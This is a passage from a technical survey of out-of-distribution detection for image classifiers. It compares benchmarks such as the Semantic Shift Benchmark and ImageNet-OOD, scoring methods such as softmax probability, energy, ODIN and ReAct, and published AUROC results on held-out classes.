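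All these overlaps can contaminate a test set with images of known classes that are labelled as unseen. This limits the best possible result. Suppose a tenth of the images labelled as unseen are ordinary images of known classes. A perfect detector would rank the other nine tenths correctly but do no better than chance on the contaminated tenth, so its AUROC would be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. Its FPR@95 would be about 9.5%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images also accepts about 95% of the contaminated ones. Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors, because one that rejects mislabelled violins for their odd lighting scores better than one that recognises them as violins.

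The last difficult case is CIFAR+10, a common benchmark that trains a classifier on four CIFAR-10 classes and takes ten unseen classes from CIFAR-100. The two datasets are separate selections from one larger collection of small web images, so the benchmark falls between a strict held-out-class test and a test on an entirely foreign source. In an example from Vaze and colleagues, the known classes are aeroplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and the unseen ones include bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. A detector might flag a porcupine because it is not a vehicle or because of its texture, and the result would look the same. Four classes are also too few for a network to learn what kind of difference separates classes. Wang and colleagues add that the CIFAR datasets have no explicit hierarchy of concepts, which makes it hard to say how different two of their classes are.

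### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to address these problems. Three of its four parts each cover one kind of object, either birds, cars or aircraft. In each of these three, the known and unseen classes come from a single dataset and differ in a clearly defined way. Vaze and colleagues also sorted the unseen classes by their similarity to the known ones.

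The bird dataset, CUB, contains 200 species and labels every photograph for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, so each species has a list of 312 frequencies. Vaze and colleagues scaled each list to unit length and measured the similarity of two species by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With only two attributes, species with the lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, and species with the lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) would have 0.6. The difficulty of an unseen species is its similarity to the known species it most resembles. Vaze and colleagues tried a million random choices of 100 known species and kept the one with the hardest unseen species, which they divided into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones.

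Vaze and colleagues used class names to sort unseen cars and aircraft by difficulty. A hard car class has the same make, model and body type as a known class but comes from a different year, while an easy one shares only the make. A hard aircraft class is another variant of a known family, such as a second version of the Airbus A330, and an easy one comes from a manufacturer with no known aircraft. They consider the car groups the least reliable, because cars with similar names do not always look alike.

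The fourth part uses the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as known classes and chooses unseen ones from the roughly 11,000 classes in a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the concept tree, where elephant falls under placental, then mammal, vertebrate and animal. Vaze and colleagues ranked the candidates by their total distance to all 1,000 known classes, then selected 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes.

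However, a sum of distances over all known classes can be misleading. With ten known classes, one candidate might be 2 steps from one class and 12 steps from each of the other nine, a total of 110. Another might be 8 steps from each of the ten, a total of 80. The second candidate counts as harder because its total is lower, even though the first is much closer to one of the known classes. The bird splits avoid this problem because they use only the most similar known class.

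### ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky started from the same 1,000 known classes but concentrated on removing ambiguous unseen ones. They excluded candidates from the wider ImageNet collection by four rules:

1. They removed the known classes themselves and every class above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for instance, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
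2. They removed the classes under "organism", where the tree mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" obviously includes cattle, but the tree does not connect the two.
3. They removed semantically grounded covariate shifts. For every pair of known classes they found the common ancestor, then treated each known class as if it covered the whole branch just below such an ancestor. In the example of dogs and vehicles, "dog" would expand to "animal" and rule out cats.
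4. They removed classes and images that people could not reliably tell from known ones.

The last rule required manual work. After the first two rules, 5,074 candidates remained, and checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have meant about five million comparisons. The researchers therefore considered only candidates with the same direct parent as a known class. Food processors and coffee makers, for example, share the parent "kitchen appliance" with microwaves. This restriction left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare, from which they chose 1,000 classes by hand. They then applied the third rule and inspected the 1,000 remaining images that most resembled known ones. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

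The shortcut assumes that classes in different branches of the tree are rarely confused, but aqualungs and scuba divers can be. The final inspection caught that pair and may have missed others. The rules also leave the benchmark with no animals, apart from a few human occupations such as nurse and astronaut, although many of the known classes are animals. The benchmark can therefore test whether a detector flags a new tool or dish, but not whether it flags a new breed of dog.

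### The Sorites benchmark

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that filtering can ever settle which images are truly OOD. They compare the question to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They measure how far each image has shifted instead of setting a cutoff.

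Their measurements use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers, and an image and a fitting caption get similar lists. Long and colleagues learned a transformation that divides each list into a semantic half and a covariate half. They trained it on captions because these are easy to edit. Changing only the object in a caption should mainly change the semantic half, and changing only the style should mainly change the covariate half. They then applied the same transformation to images.

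An image's semantic shift is the distance between its semantic half and that of the tenth nearest image from the 1,000 known ImageNet classes. The tenth nearest image is used instead of the nearest to reduce noise. Covariate shift is measured in the same way, and each scale is divided into eight levels, which gives a grid of 64 cells for about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images.

Few images combine a large semantic shift with a small covariate shift. Of the roughly one million images at the lowest semantic level, 91% are also in the two lowest covariate levels, compared with less than 2% of those at the highest semantic level. Images of very different objects therefore tend to look different in other ways too, even though they come from the same collection.

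Part of this correlation could come from imperfect separation of the two halves. Long and colleagues tested the separation by using each half to classify ImageNet images. The semantic half reached 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% of the complete list. The covariate half reached only 7.3%, but that is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so it still contains some information about the class.

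To fill the sparse cells and add more styles, they also generated images in 51 styles, with 5,000 images per cell. This balances the grid, but generated images can have patterns that no photograph has.

The table shows how closely the known and unseen images in each test set are related.

| Test set | Known classes | Unseen images | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, birds | 100 | 100 classes | One dataset |
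| Semantic Shift Benchmark, cars | 98 | 98 classes | One dataset |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, aircraft | 50 | 50 classes | One dataset |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,000 classes | One collection procedure |
| ImageNet-OOD | 1,000 | 637 classes | One collection procedure |
| Sorites benchmark, photographs | 1,000 | 64 cells, sorted by distance | One collection procedure |
| Sorites benchmark, generated images | 1,000 | 64 cells, sorted by distance | None |

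Only the bird, car and aircraft tests are strictly held-out-class tests. The ImageNet tests come close, because ImageNet's classes were all collected in the same way. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that test sets from other sources can introduce hidden covariate shifts even after careful manual selection.

### How far low-level statistics go

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show how much a detector can gain from such shifts. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and used only its first layer. For each filter in that layer, they recorded the mean and standard deviation of its responses across the picture, which discards the positions of the responses and most of the information about shape. They then fitted a mixture of three bell curves to these values for the training digits and scored each new picture by how probable its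 values were under that mixture.

They tested this score on two datasets they called near-OOD (letters and clothing) and four they called far-OOD (textures, objects and scenes). The AUROC was between 99.79% and 99.97% on all six. Using the top softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of only 88.77% on the letters. The fine-tuning step in their method, which makes the statistics of the training images more uniform, may have helped.

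Yang, Zhou and Liu added digits from other sources to the known data, using scanned digits from the US postal service and street numbers. A digit classifier should accept these images because their classes are known. The score's AUROC fell to 70.27% for near-OOD data and 72.58% for far-OOD data. The score had been detecting any image that did not look like MNIST, even if it showed a known digit.

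A nearly perfect result across datasets is therefore no evidence of whether a detector recognises new classes, since it could get that result either way. The experiment is limited because white digits on a black background are unusually uniform, and because Yang, Zhou and Liu did not try the score on held-out digits. But the problem also occurs outside MNIST. Ahmed and Courville's colour detector separated CIFAR-10 from most other datasets but was almost useless for detecting held-out classes.

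The held-out-class test has the opposite weakness in that it cannot show whether a detector tolerates covariate shift. In another experiment, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network on chest X-rays from one region of Spain to diagnose COVID-19. They wanted the detector to accept chest X-rays from other hospitals but reject CT scans and X-rays of hands. A detector could do very well on held-out classes from the Spanish collection and still reject every chest X-ray from a new hospital.

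### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Out-of-distribution data are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they barely do. The terms are useful for rough comparisons, but researchers have not agreed on the boundary between them. Kim and colleagues call images of street numbers far-OOD when CIFAR-100 is the known data. Vaze and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, but they compared street numbers with random noise and called them near-OOD.

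The terms near-OOD and far-OOD also don't distinguish a new class from a new data source. Yang, Zhou and Liu count pictures of clothing as near-OOD for handwritten digits because both have a similar background style, although clothing and digits have little else in common. They count the same pictures as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. A sketch of a known dog breed differs greatly in style from a photograph but shows no new class.

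Long and colleagues' grid has no natural boundary either. The number of images rises smoothly from 1.0 million at the lowest semantic level to 2.2 million at the fifth, then falls to 0.9 million at the eighth. Difficulty also doesn't jump suddenly, since the AUROC of most detectors they tested rose with the semantic level, by almost 40 points over the whole range.

Unseen classes from the same dataset can be close to the known classes or far from them. In the car part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, an unseen class may be a different car model or only a different year of a car the network was trained on. Across birds, cars and aircraft, scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC 8 to 12 points lower for the hard unseen classes than for the easy ones. Classes from another dataset can also be closer to the known classes than unseen classes from the same dataset are. If the known classes are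 the CIFAR-10 animals, the wolves in CIFAR-100 are much closer to them in meaning than the held-out CIFAR-10 trucks.

A shared dataset limits covariate shift, but the semantic shift can still be small or large. Two studies can therefore both report results for "unseen classes from the same dataset" even though their detectors faced very different tasks.

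## What uncertainty measures and OOD detectors compute

Uncertainty measures use only a classifier's predicted probabilities. Logit-magnitude scores use the size of the logits, and dedicated OOD detectors also use other information, such as the features, the training images or a collection of extra images.

For example, suppose a classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses is given four pictures: two of cats, one of a fox and one of a frog. The logits below are invented.

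| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Top probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, known | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Cat that resembles a dog, known | 9, 8.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 9 | 9.47 |
| Fox, unseen | 5, 4.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5 | 5.49 |
| Frog, unseen | 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.00 |

The frog picture provides only weak evidence for "cat", but even less for the other two classes. Each of its logits is exactly 4 lower than the corresponding logit for the clear cat. Softmax therefore gives both pictures the same probabilities, so no score computed from these probabilities can separate them, but the maximum logit can because it is 4 lower for the frog.

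Pairing each cat with each unseen animal gives an AUROC of 62.5% for the top probability and for entropy, and 100% for the maximum logit and for energy. The maximum logit and energy do better only because the invented numbers suit them. If all three of the fox's logits were 5 higher, its probabilities would stay the same, but its maximum logit would be 10, higher than either cat's, and the AUROC of the maximum logit would fall to 50%.

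### Maximum softmax probability and entropy

Let K be the number of known classes, z₁ to z_K the logits and p₁ to p_K the probabilities. The two simplest uncertainty measures are

maximum softmax probability = max p_k

entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

where log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and log K, about 1.10 for three classes, if all classes are equally likely. High entropy suggests an unseen class, so a detector uses its negative as the score.

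Entropy also depends on how the probability is spread over the other classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.95, although the top probability is the same. In practice, entropy and the top probability seldom differ much as measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those of the top probability.

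Both measures rely on a classifier being uncertain between the known classes when a picture belongs to none of them. This holds for the fox but not for the frog. The ambiguous cat is also a problem, because the network is uncertain about it even though its class is known. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such scores measure label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which known class is right, not uncertainty about whether any of them is.

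### Ensemble entropy and its two parts

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. To compute its entropy, one averages the probabilities from all M networks and takes the entropy of the average. This total splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the networks + mutual information

The average entropy, also called expected entropy, measures how spread out each network's probabilities are on average, while mutual information measures how much the predictions differ between networks. Suppose two networks both give a picture probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The total entropy is 0.69, all of it expected entropy, and the mutual information is 0. If one network instead gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and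 0.5, so the total entropy is still 0.69, but all of it is mutual information.

Researchers use this split to separate two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, usually estimated by mutual information, is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, usually estimated by expected entropy, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with a photograph too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog, and more training data would not remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the division is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the type of model and features chosen.

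Mutual information is attractive for detecting unseen classes because it could be low for the ambiguous cat. The networks were all trained on many cats and dogs, so they should agree that the picture could be either. They were not trained on foxes, so nothing in training forced them to make the same predictions for a fox. This assumes that networks agree where the training data determine the prediction and disagree elsewhere. The assumption can fail if they have all learned the same features.

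Mutual information can also be low when networks disagree. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the networks predict different labels, but the mutual information is 0.02. Gillis and Trappenberg describe comparing networks in pairs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This gives 0.04 for the same two networks. However, it has no upper limit, so a single network that gives some class a probability near zero can dominate the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem but is less sensitive to disagreement.

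All these measures need several sets of predictions. A deep ensemble trains each network separately, so training compute rises in proportion to the number of networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train because it uses a single network, run many times with different units randomly switched off, but the resulting predictions are similar to one another. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights, so one can sample as many networks as needed.

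Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, sampled 500 networks in this way. Besides ensemble entropy and mutual information, they tested a score that averages each class's logit over all 500 networks and takes the largest average. If one network gives a picture logits of 9, −1 and −1 and another gives −1, 9 and −1, the averages are 4, 4 and −1. The maximum falls from 9 to 4 because the networks disagree, so this score reflects both disagreement and the size of the logits.

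### Maximum logit and energy

The two main logit-magnitude scores are

maximum logit = max z_k

negative energy = log Σ exp(z_k)

Higher values mean the picture looks more familiar. Energy has the opposite sign, so a high energy suggests an unseen class. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) adds a temperature, T, to the definition of energy, which divides the logits and multiplies the result. With T set to 1, there is nothing to tune.

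The top probability, the maximum logit and energy are closely related:

log of the top probability = maximum logit − negative energy

For the clear cat this is 8 − 8.003, and for the frog it is 4 − 4.003. Both give −0.003, which corresponds to a probability of 0.997. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction is harmful because both quantities tend to be higher for known data, so subtracting one from the other discards information that could help. They give an example with two real images and a network trained on CIFAR-10. The top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a street number, while negative energy was 11.19 and 7.11. The example shows that negative energy can differ clearly when the top probability barely does. But it is one chosen pair, and the street number comes from a different dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens with held-out classes.

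*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason for using logits. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many look alike, so the probability for a familiar object is spread over several labels. The top probability is then low even though the object is known, as with the cat that resembles a dog. The maximum logit stays high because another strong logit does not reduce it. This fits the paper's finding that the maximum logit hardly helped on CIFAR-10, whose classes are fairly distinct, but helped more on datasets with hundreds of classes.

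Logit-magnitude scores rely on known images producing larger logits than unfamiliar ones. The logits come from multiplying the features by fixed weights, so an image with small features generally has small logits. Wang and colleagues trained an extra layer that reduced the features to two numbers to plot them. In the plots for CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset CUB, known images had larger features than unfamiliar ones. Vaze and colleagues had adopted the maximum logit for open-set recognition for the same reason.

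Softmax preserves some information about the size of the features, because it cancels a constant added to every logit but not a factor that multiplies them. Halving the features of the clear cat would give logits of 4, 1 and 0.5 and reduce the top probability from 0.997 to 0.93. The maximum logit would fall much more, from 8 to 4. Wang and colleagues call the maximum logit and energy, but not the top probability, "magnitude aware", although the top probability also depends on magnitude, only less strongly.

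To explain why known pictures have larger logits, Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data. For each training picture, training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the largest logit dominates the energy. They therefore treat a picture's low energy as a sign that the training distribution contains many pictures like it.

The usual training loss does not guarantee that known pictures have larger logits, so this argument needs experimental support. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is exactly the same for logits of 8, 2 and 1 as for 4, −2 and −3. Training rewards a large difference between the correct logit and the rest, but it does not directly reward a high overall level.

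### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced ODIN, which changes the top softmax probability in two ways. It first divides every logit by a temperature T. In the notation of *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021), the score is

ODIN score = max over c of exp(z_c ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

With a temperature of 1,000, the top probabilities in the example become 0.3348 for the clear cat, 0.3343 for the ambiguous cat, 0.3338 for the fox and 0.3348 for the frog. These values are all close to one third, but AUROC depends only on their order. At such high temperatures, the order depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit is above the average. This makes the ambiguous cat easier to distinguish from the fox, but the clear cat and the frog still tie. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the top probability unchanged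 at any temperature, so temperature scaling does not turn it into a logit-magnitude score.

The second change is to the picture. ODIN calculates how each pixel affects the top probability, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) writes this as

x′ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log max p_k(x))

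where ∇ₓ denotes the rate of change with respect to each pixel. The altered picture then goes through the network again. The idea is that the same small change raises the score more for known pictures than for unfamiliar ones. It can therefore separate two pictures with the same original probabilities, but it requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass for every picture.

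T and ε are hard to choose. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method tried 21 values of ε on a validation set that was half known images and half OOD images, and repeated the search for each OOD dataset. In a held-out-class test, this would mean tuning the detector on the classes that are supposed to be unseen. Tuning it on another OOD dataset avoids this, but the best settings for scenes or street numbers may not suit a new kind of animal. *Generalized ODIN* searches using only known images, and has the network learn a temperature for each input.

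### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector ignores the probabilities and checks whether a picture's features lie near those of a known class. It computes the average features μ_c of each class in the training set, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. If f is the list of features of a new picture, then

Mahalanobis score = −min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

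The matrix adjusts the distance for the usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1. A picture that differs from the class average by 2 units in only the first feature has a squared distance of 2² ÷ 4 = 1. If it differs by 2 units in only the second feature, the squared distance is 2² ÷ 1 = 4, because a deviation of that size is more unusual in the second feature.

The method assumes that the known classes form Gaussian clusters of similar shape and that unseen classes lie outside all of them. But the network learned its features to distinguish the known classes. If it tells cats from dogs by features that foxes share with dogs, a fox may fall inside the dog cluster.

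Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the clusters. They store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new picture to its k-th nearest neighbour:

nearest-neighbour distance = ‖f(x) − f(x_k)‖

A large distance suggests an unseen class. With k = 1, a single odd training image can cause errors, while a very large k makes small groups harder to distinguish.

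Raina and Schmah measure the distance between lists of logits instead of features. This retains the logits' overall size, so the clear cat and the frog, which have identical probabilities, are 6.9 units apart. They also propose a version that uses the classes. It finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour within each class, adds the smallest of these distances to the ordinary distance, and subtracts the average of the others. If the class distances are 2, 9 and 10, the adjustment is 2 − 9.5 = −7.5. If they are 5, 6 and 7, it is only −1.5, so a picture that lies between classes looks less familiar than one that clearly belongs to a single class.

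### ReAct and ViM

ReAct assumes that unfamiliar pictures sometimes trigger a few features unusually strongly, which can produce a large logit from very little evidence. It limits every feature to a maximum value c before the final layer:

capped feature = min(feature, c)

The cap is usually a high percentile of the feature values in the training set. Suppose the weights for cat are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A known cat with features 3, 3 and 2.5 has a logit of 5.5, while an unseen animal with features 1, 2 and 9 has a logit of 10.5. A cap of 3 leaves the known cat's logit unchanged but reduces the unseen animal's to 4.5, so the known cat now scores higher. The cap can also lower the score of a picture from a known class that has one legitimately strong feature.

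ReAct only changes the features, so it needs a separate scoring rule to detect OOD inputs. Researchers often use energy, but Wang and colleagues note that ReAct works with any scoring rule.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of a new picture's features falls outside them. This remainder, the residual, should be small for known pictures. ViM scales its length by a constant α so that on the training set it is, on average, as large as the maximum logit. The result serves as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class, and its softmax probability indicates how unfamiliar the picture is:

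virtual logit v = α × length of the residual

probability of the virtual class = exp(v) ÷ (exp(v) + Σ exp(z_k))

If the clear cat and the frog both have a virtual logit of 6, the virtual class gets a probability of 12% for the cat and 88% for the frog. The virtual logit does not change with the other three logits, so the constant difference between the cat's and the frog's logits no longer cancels. ViM therefore combines the information used by energy with the residual. It also assumes that new classes use directions in feature space that the known classes hardly use, which is less likely if a new class closely resembles a known one.

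### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the training and leaves the score alone. The network learns the known classes as usual but also receives a collection of extra pictures, for which the target is equal probability for every known class:

loss = −log p_y for a known picture + λ × [−(1/K) Σ log p_k] for an extra picture

Here y is the correct class and λ determines how much the extra pictures count. With three classes, the part in square brackets is 1.10 when the probabilities are equal and 4.34 for the frog's probabilities, so training strongly discourages such one-sided predictions. After training, a detector can use the top probability or any other score.

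Liu and colleagues developed a version for energy. It adds two penalties during a final period of training:

penalty = max(0, E(known) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(extra))²

E is the energy of a picture. The first term penalises known pictures with an energy above m_in, and the second penalises extra pictures with an energy below m_out. Choosing these limits may also need unfamiliar data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, derives the limits from the energies of known and OOD validation pictures.

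Both versions assume that what the network learns from the extra pictures carries over to the unseen classes. The extra pictures must also exclude those classes. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images and removed all images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Removing these images would not be enough if trucks were a held-out class, because other pictures of trucks could remain and the network would train on them.

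### OpenMax and reciprocal points

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax was an early attempt to give deep networks an "unknown" output. It measures how far each correctly classified training picture is from its class average and uses the largest distances to model how far a genuine member of the class can be from that average. If a new picture is further away than this model predicts, OpenMax moves part of the class's logit to an extra "unknown" class before applying softmax.

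Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, use a related procedure. They fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest 5% of distances in each class. For a distance d, it gives an outlier probability of

1 − exp(−(|d − τ| ÷ λ)^κ)

where τ, λ and κ are the fitted shift, scale and shape. Their system rejects pictures whose outlier probability exceeds a chosen limit. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it depends on distances from class averages, but it models only the far end of each class.

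Unlike a class centre, a reciprocal point represents everything outside its class. The network learns one for each known class during training. The further a picture's features are from the reciprocal point for cats, the more likely the picture is to show a cat. Vaze and colleagues explain that the score is the largest distance from any reciprocal point, so a picture close to all of them is treated as showing an unseen class. An extended version also generates artificial examples during training and pushes them towards equal distances from all the points.

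### What each method needs beyond a trained classifier

Apart from a threshold, the requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Additional requirement | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy | None | None |
| Ensemble entropy, mutual information | Several networks, or repeated runs of one | Number of networks or runs |
| Maximum logit, energy | None | None, if energy uses a temperature of 1 |
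| ODIN | Extra passes through the network; OOD validation images in the original version | Temperature and ε |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features and labels of the training images | Which layer supplies the features |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored features of the training images | k |
| ReAct | Features of the training images, and another score | Cap |
| ViM | Features of the training images | Number of main directions |
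| Outlier exposure | Extra images and further training | λ and the choice of images |
| OpenMax | Features or logits of the training images | Number of extreme distances |
| Reciprocal points | A different training procedure | Training settings |

These requirements affect how fair a comparison is. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train as a single network, and a detector with outlier exposure is trained on images that the others don't use. Either can outperform a single network's top probability even if that probability is no worse as a summary of the network's predictions.

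### Where the maximum logit and energy belong

The maximum logit and energy are hard to classify as either uncertainty measures or dedicated detectors. Like uncertainty measures, they are computed from the classifier's ordinary output alone. But they are not functions of the predicted probabilities, and a high value does not mean that the network gives one label a high probability. In the example, the ambiguous cat has the highest maximum logit, although the network gives cat and dog similar probabilities.

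A score's origin does not settle whether it is an open-set method or an OOD method. Wang and colleagues list the maximum logit as an open-set method, following Vaze and colleagues, and energy as an OOD method. But Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the maximum logit for OOD detection in 2019, two years before Vaze and colleagues used it for open-set recognition.

Negative energy and the maximum logit are mathematically very similar. Negative energy is never the smaller of the two, and it exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The difference is largest when all the logits are equal and almost zero when one is far ahead. The two scores can still rank pictures differently. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 have a lower maximum than 5.5, 0 and 0, but a higher negative energy (6.1 against 5.5). Relative to the maximum logit, negative energy therefore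 gives higher scores to pictures that resemble several known classes, whether or not their own class is known.

Researchers nevertheless group them differently. Li and colleagues classify both as logit-based methods, along with the top probability and entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg list energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance as refinements of the top probability.

Suppose a study of held-out classes finds that energy ranks first, the top probability second and Mahalanobis distance third. Under Li and colleagues' grouping, the simple output-based scores come out ahead, but the same results favor OOD detectors if energy is classed as one because it was designed as one. A claim that uncertainty measures beat OOD detectors therefore means little unless it specifies where these two scores belong. Reporting them as a separate group avoids the problem.

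The same separation helps with ReAct and ViM, since ViM contains the energy score and ReAct often uses it. If either beats the top probability, the gain may come entirely from using the size of the logits. Only a comparison with the energy score on the same network can show whether ReAct's cap or ViM's residual adds anything.

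## How the scores compare on unseen classes in image datasets

In published comparisons on unseen classes, a dedicated OOD detector may beat the top softmax probability, tie with it or do worse. Sometimes the same detector does all three. One point of AUROC is one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred, so it is reasonable to treat gaps of less than a point as ties.

### The same scores on foreign datasets and held-out classes

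In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested the same scores on both OOD detection and open-set recognition. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, from scratch and averaged the results over five runs. For the usual OOD test, the network learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the unfamiliar images came from six other datasets of street numbers, textures and scenes. For the open-set tests, they trained new networks on only some of the classes.

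The largest reversal was for generalised ODIN, a version of ODIN in which the network learns its own temperature. On the foreign datasets it averaged 97.2% AUROC, against 93.4% for the top softmax probability. On four open-set tests it averaged 86.2%, and the top softmax probability averaged 88.9%. Two of these tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, take their unseen classes from CIFAR-100. Only the other two are strict held-out-class tests, and the table shows them separately. The table also includes ASH, which deletes most of an image's feature values and keeps the strongest, and SHE, which compares the features with those of training images from each class.

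| Score | Six foreign datasets | Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | Held-out TinyImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 93.4% | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 94.4% | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| Energy | 94.5% | 92.5% | 81.3% |
| Energy with ReAct | 93.5% | 92.6% | 81.7% |
| ODIN | 92.2% | 89.8% or 59.8% | 81.0% |
| Generalised ODIN | 97.2% | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Maximum logit with ASH | 89.3% | 89.2% | 78.8% |
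| Maximum logit with SHE | 81.7% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

Generalised ODIN was worse than the top probability on both strict tests, by 1.6 and 3.8 points. The maximum logit and energy tied with the top probability on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet. ReAct also beat it, but energy without ReAct did almost as well, so most of ReAct's lead comes from using the size of the logits, and its cap adds very little.

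ODIN's results need some care because Wang and colleagues print two values for held-out CIFAR-10 classes, exactly 30 points apart. The two tables agree on the maximum logit, energy and their ReAct versions, so at least one ODIN value is presumably a misprint. Their printed average for ODIN on the foreign datasets (90.9%) also doesn't match the six individual results, which average 92.2%. The TinyImageNet result is the same in both tables and puts ODIN 1.1 points ahead of the top probability.

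ASH and SHE did worse than the top probability on both held-out classes and foreign datasets, so their results are not evidence that new classes are especially difficult for them. Most of the scores keep roughly the same order in both kinds of test. The main exception is generalised ODIN, which fell from first place on the foreign datasets to below the top probability on held-out classes. Another is SEM, a score from Yang, Zhou and Liu's work on full-spectrum detection, which reached 73.7% on the foreign datasets but only 40.2% on held-out CIFAR-10 classes, which is worse than guessing.

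The pattern partly depends on the network. With DenseNet-121, a deeper network, generalised ODIN's lead on the foreign datasets shrank to half a point, but its deficits on the two strict tests stayed at 1.3 and 3.5 points. ASH now beat the top probability by 1.1 points on TinyImageNet and tied with it on CIFAR-10. SHE still trailed the top probability by almost 13 points on CIFAR-10 but tied with it on TinyImageNet.

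The training method can also change how the scores compare on foreign datasets while barely affecting the comparison on held-out classes. When Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, energy fell 4.3 points behind the top probability on the foreign datasets. Its leads on held-out classes stayed almost the same, at 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet.

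Training with reciprocal points, the open-set method, raised the top probability's AUROC to 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% on TinyImageNet. Closed-set accuracy on TinyImageNet also rose, from 83.4% to 86.9%, so a better classifier may account for some of the gain. With the same training, the maximum logit's AUROC reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 84.8% on TinyImageNet.

### ImageNet classes, birds, cars and aircraft

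The maximum logit and energy scores lose their small lead on larger images. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on the Semantic Shift Benchmark with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18.

| Score | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Birds, easy | Birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 80.2% | 75.0% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| Maximum logit | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
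| Energy | 79.8% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 79.1% |
| Energy with ReAct | 79.8% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 79.1% |
| ODIN | 74.6% | 75.3% | 86.2% | 73.9% |

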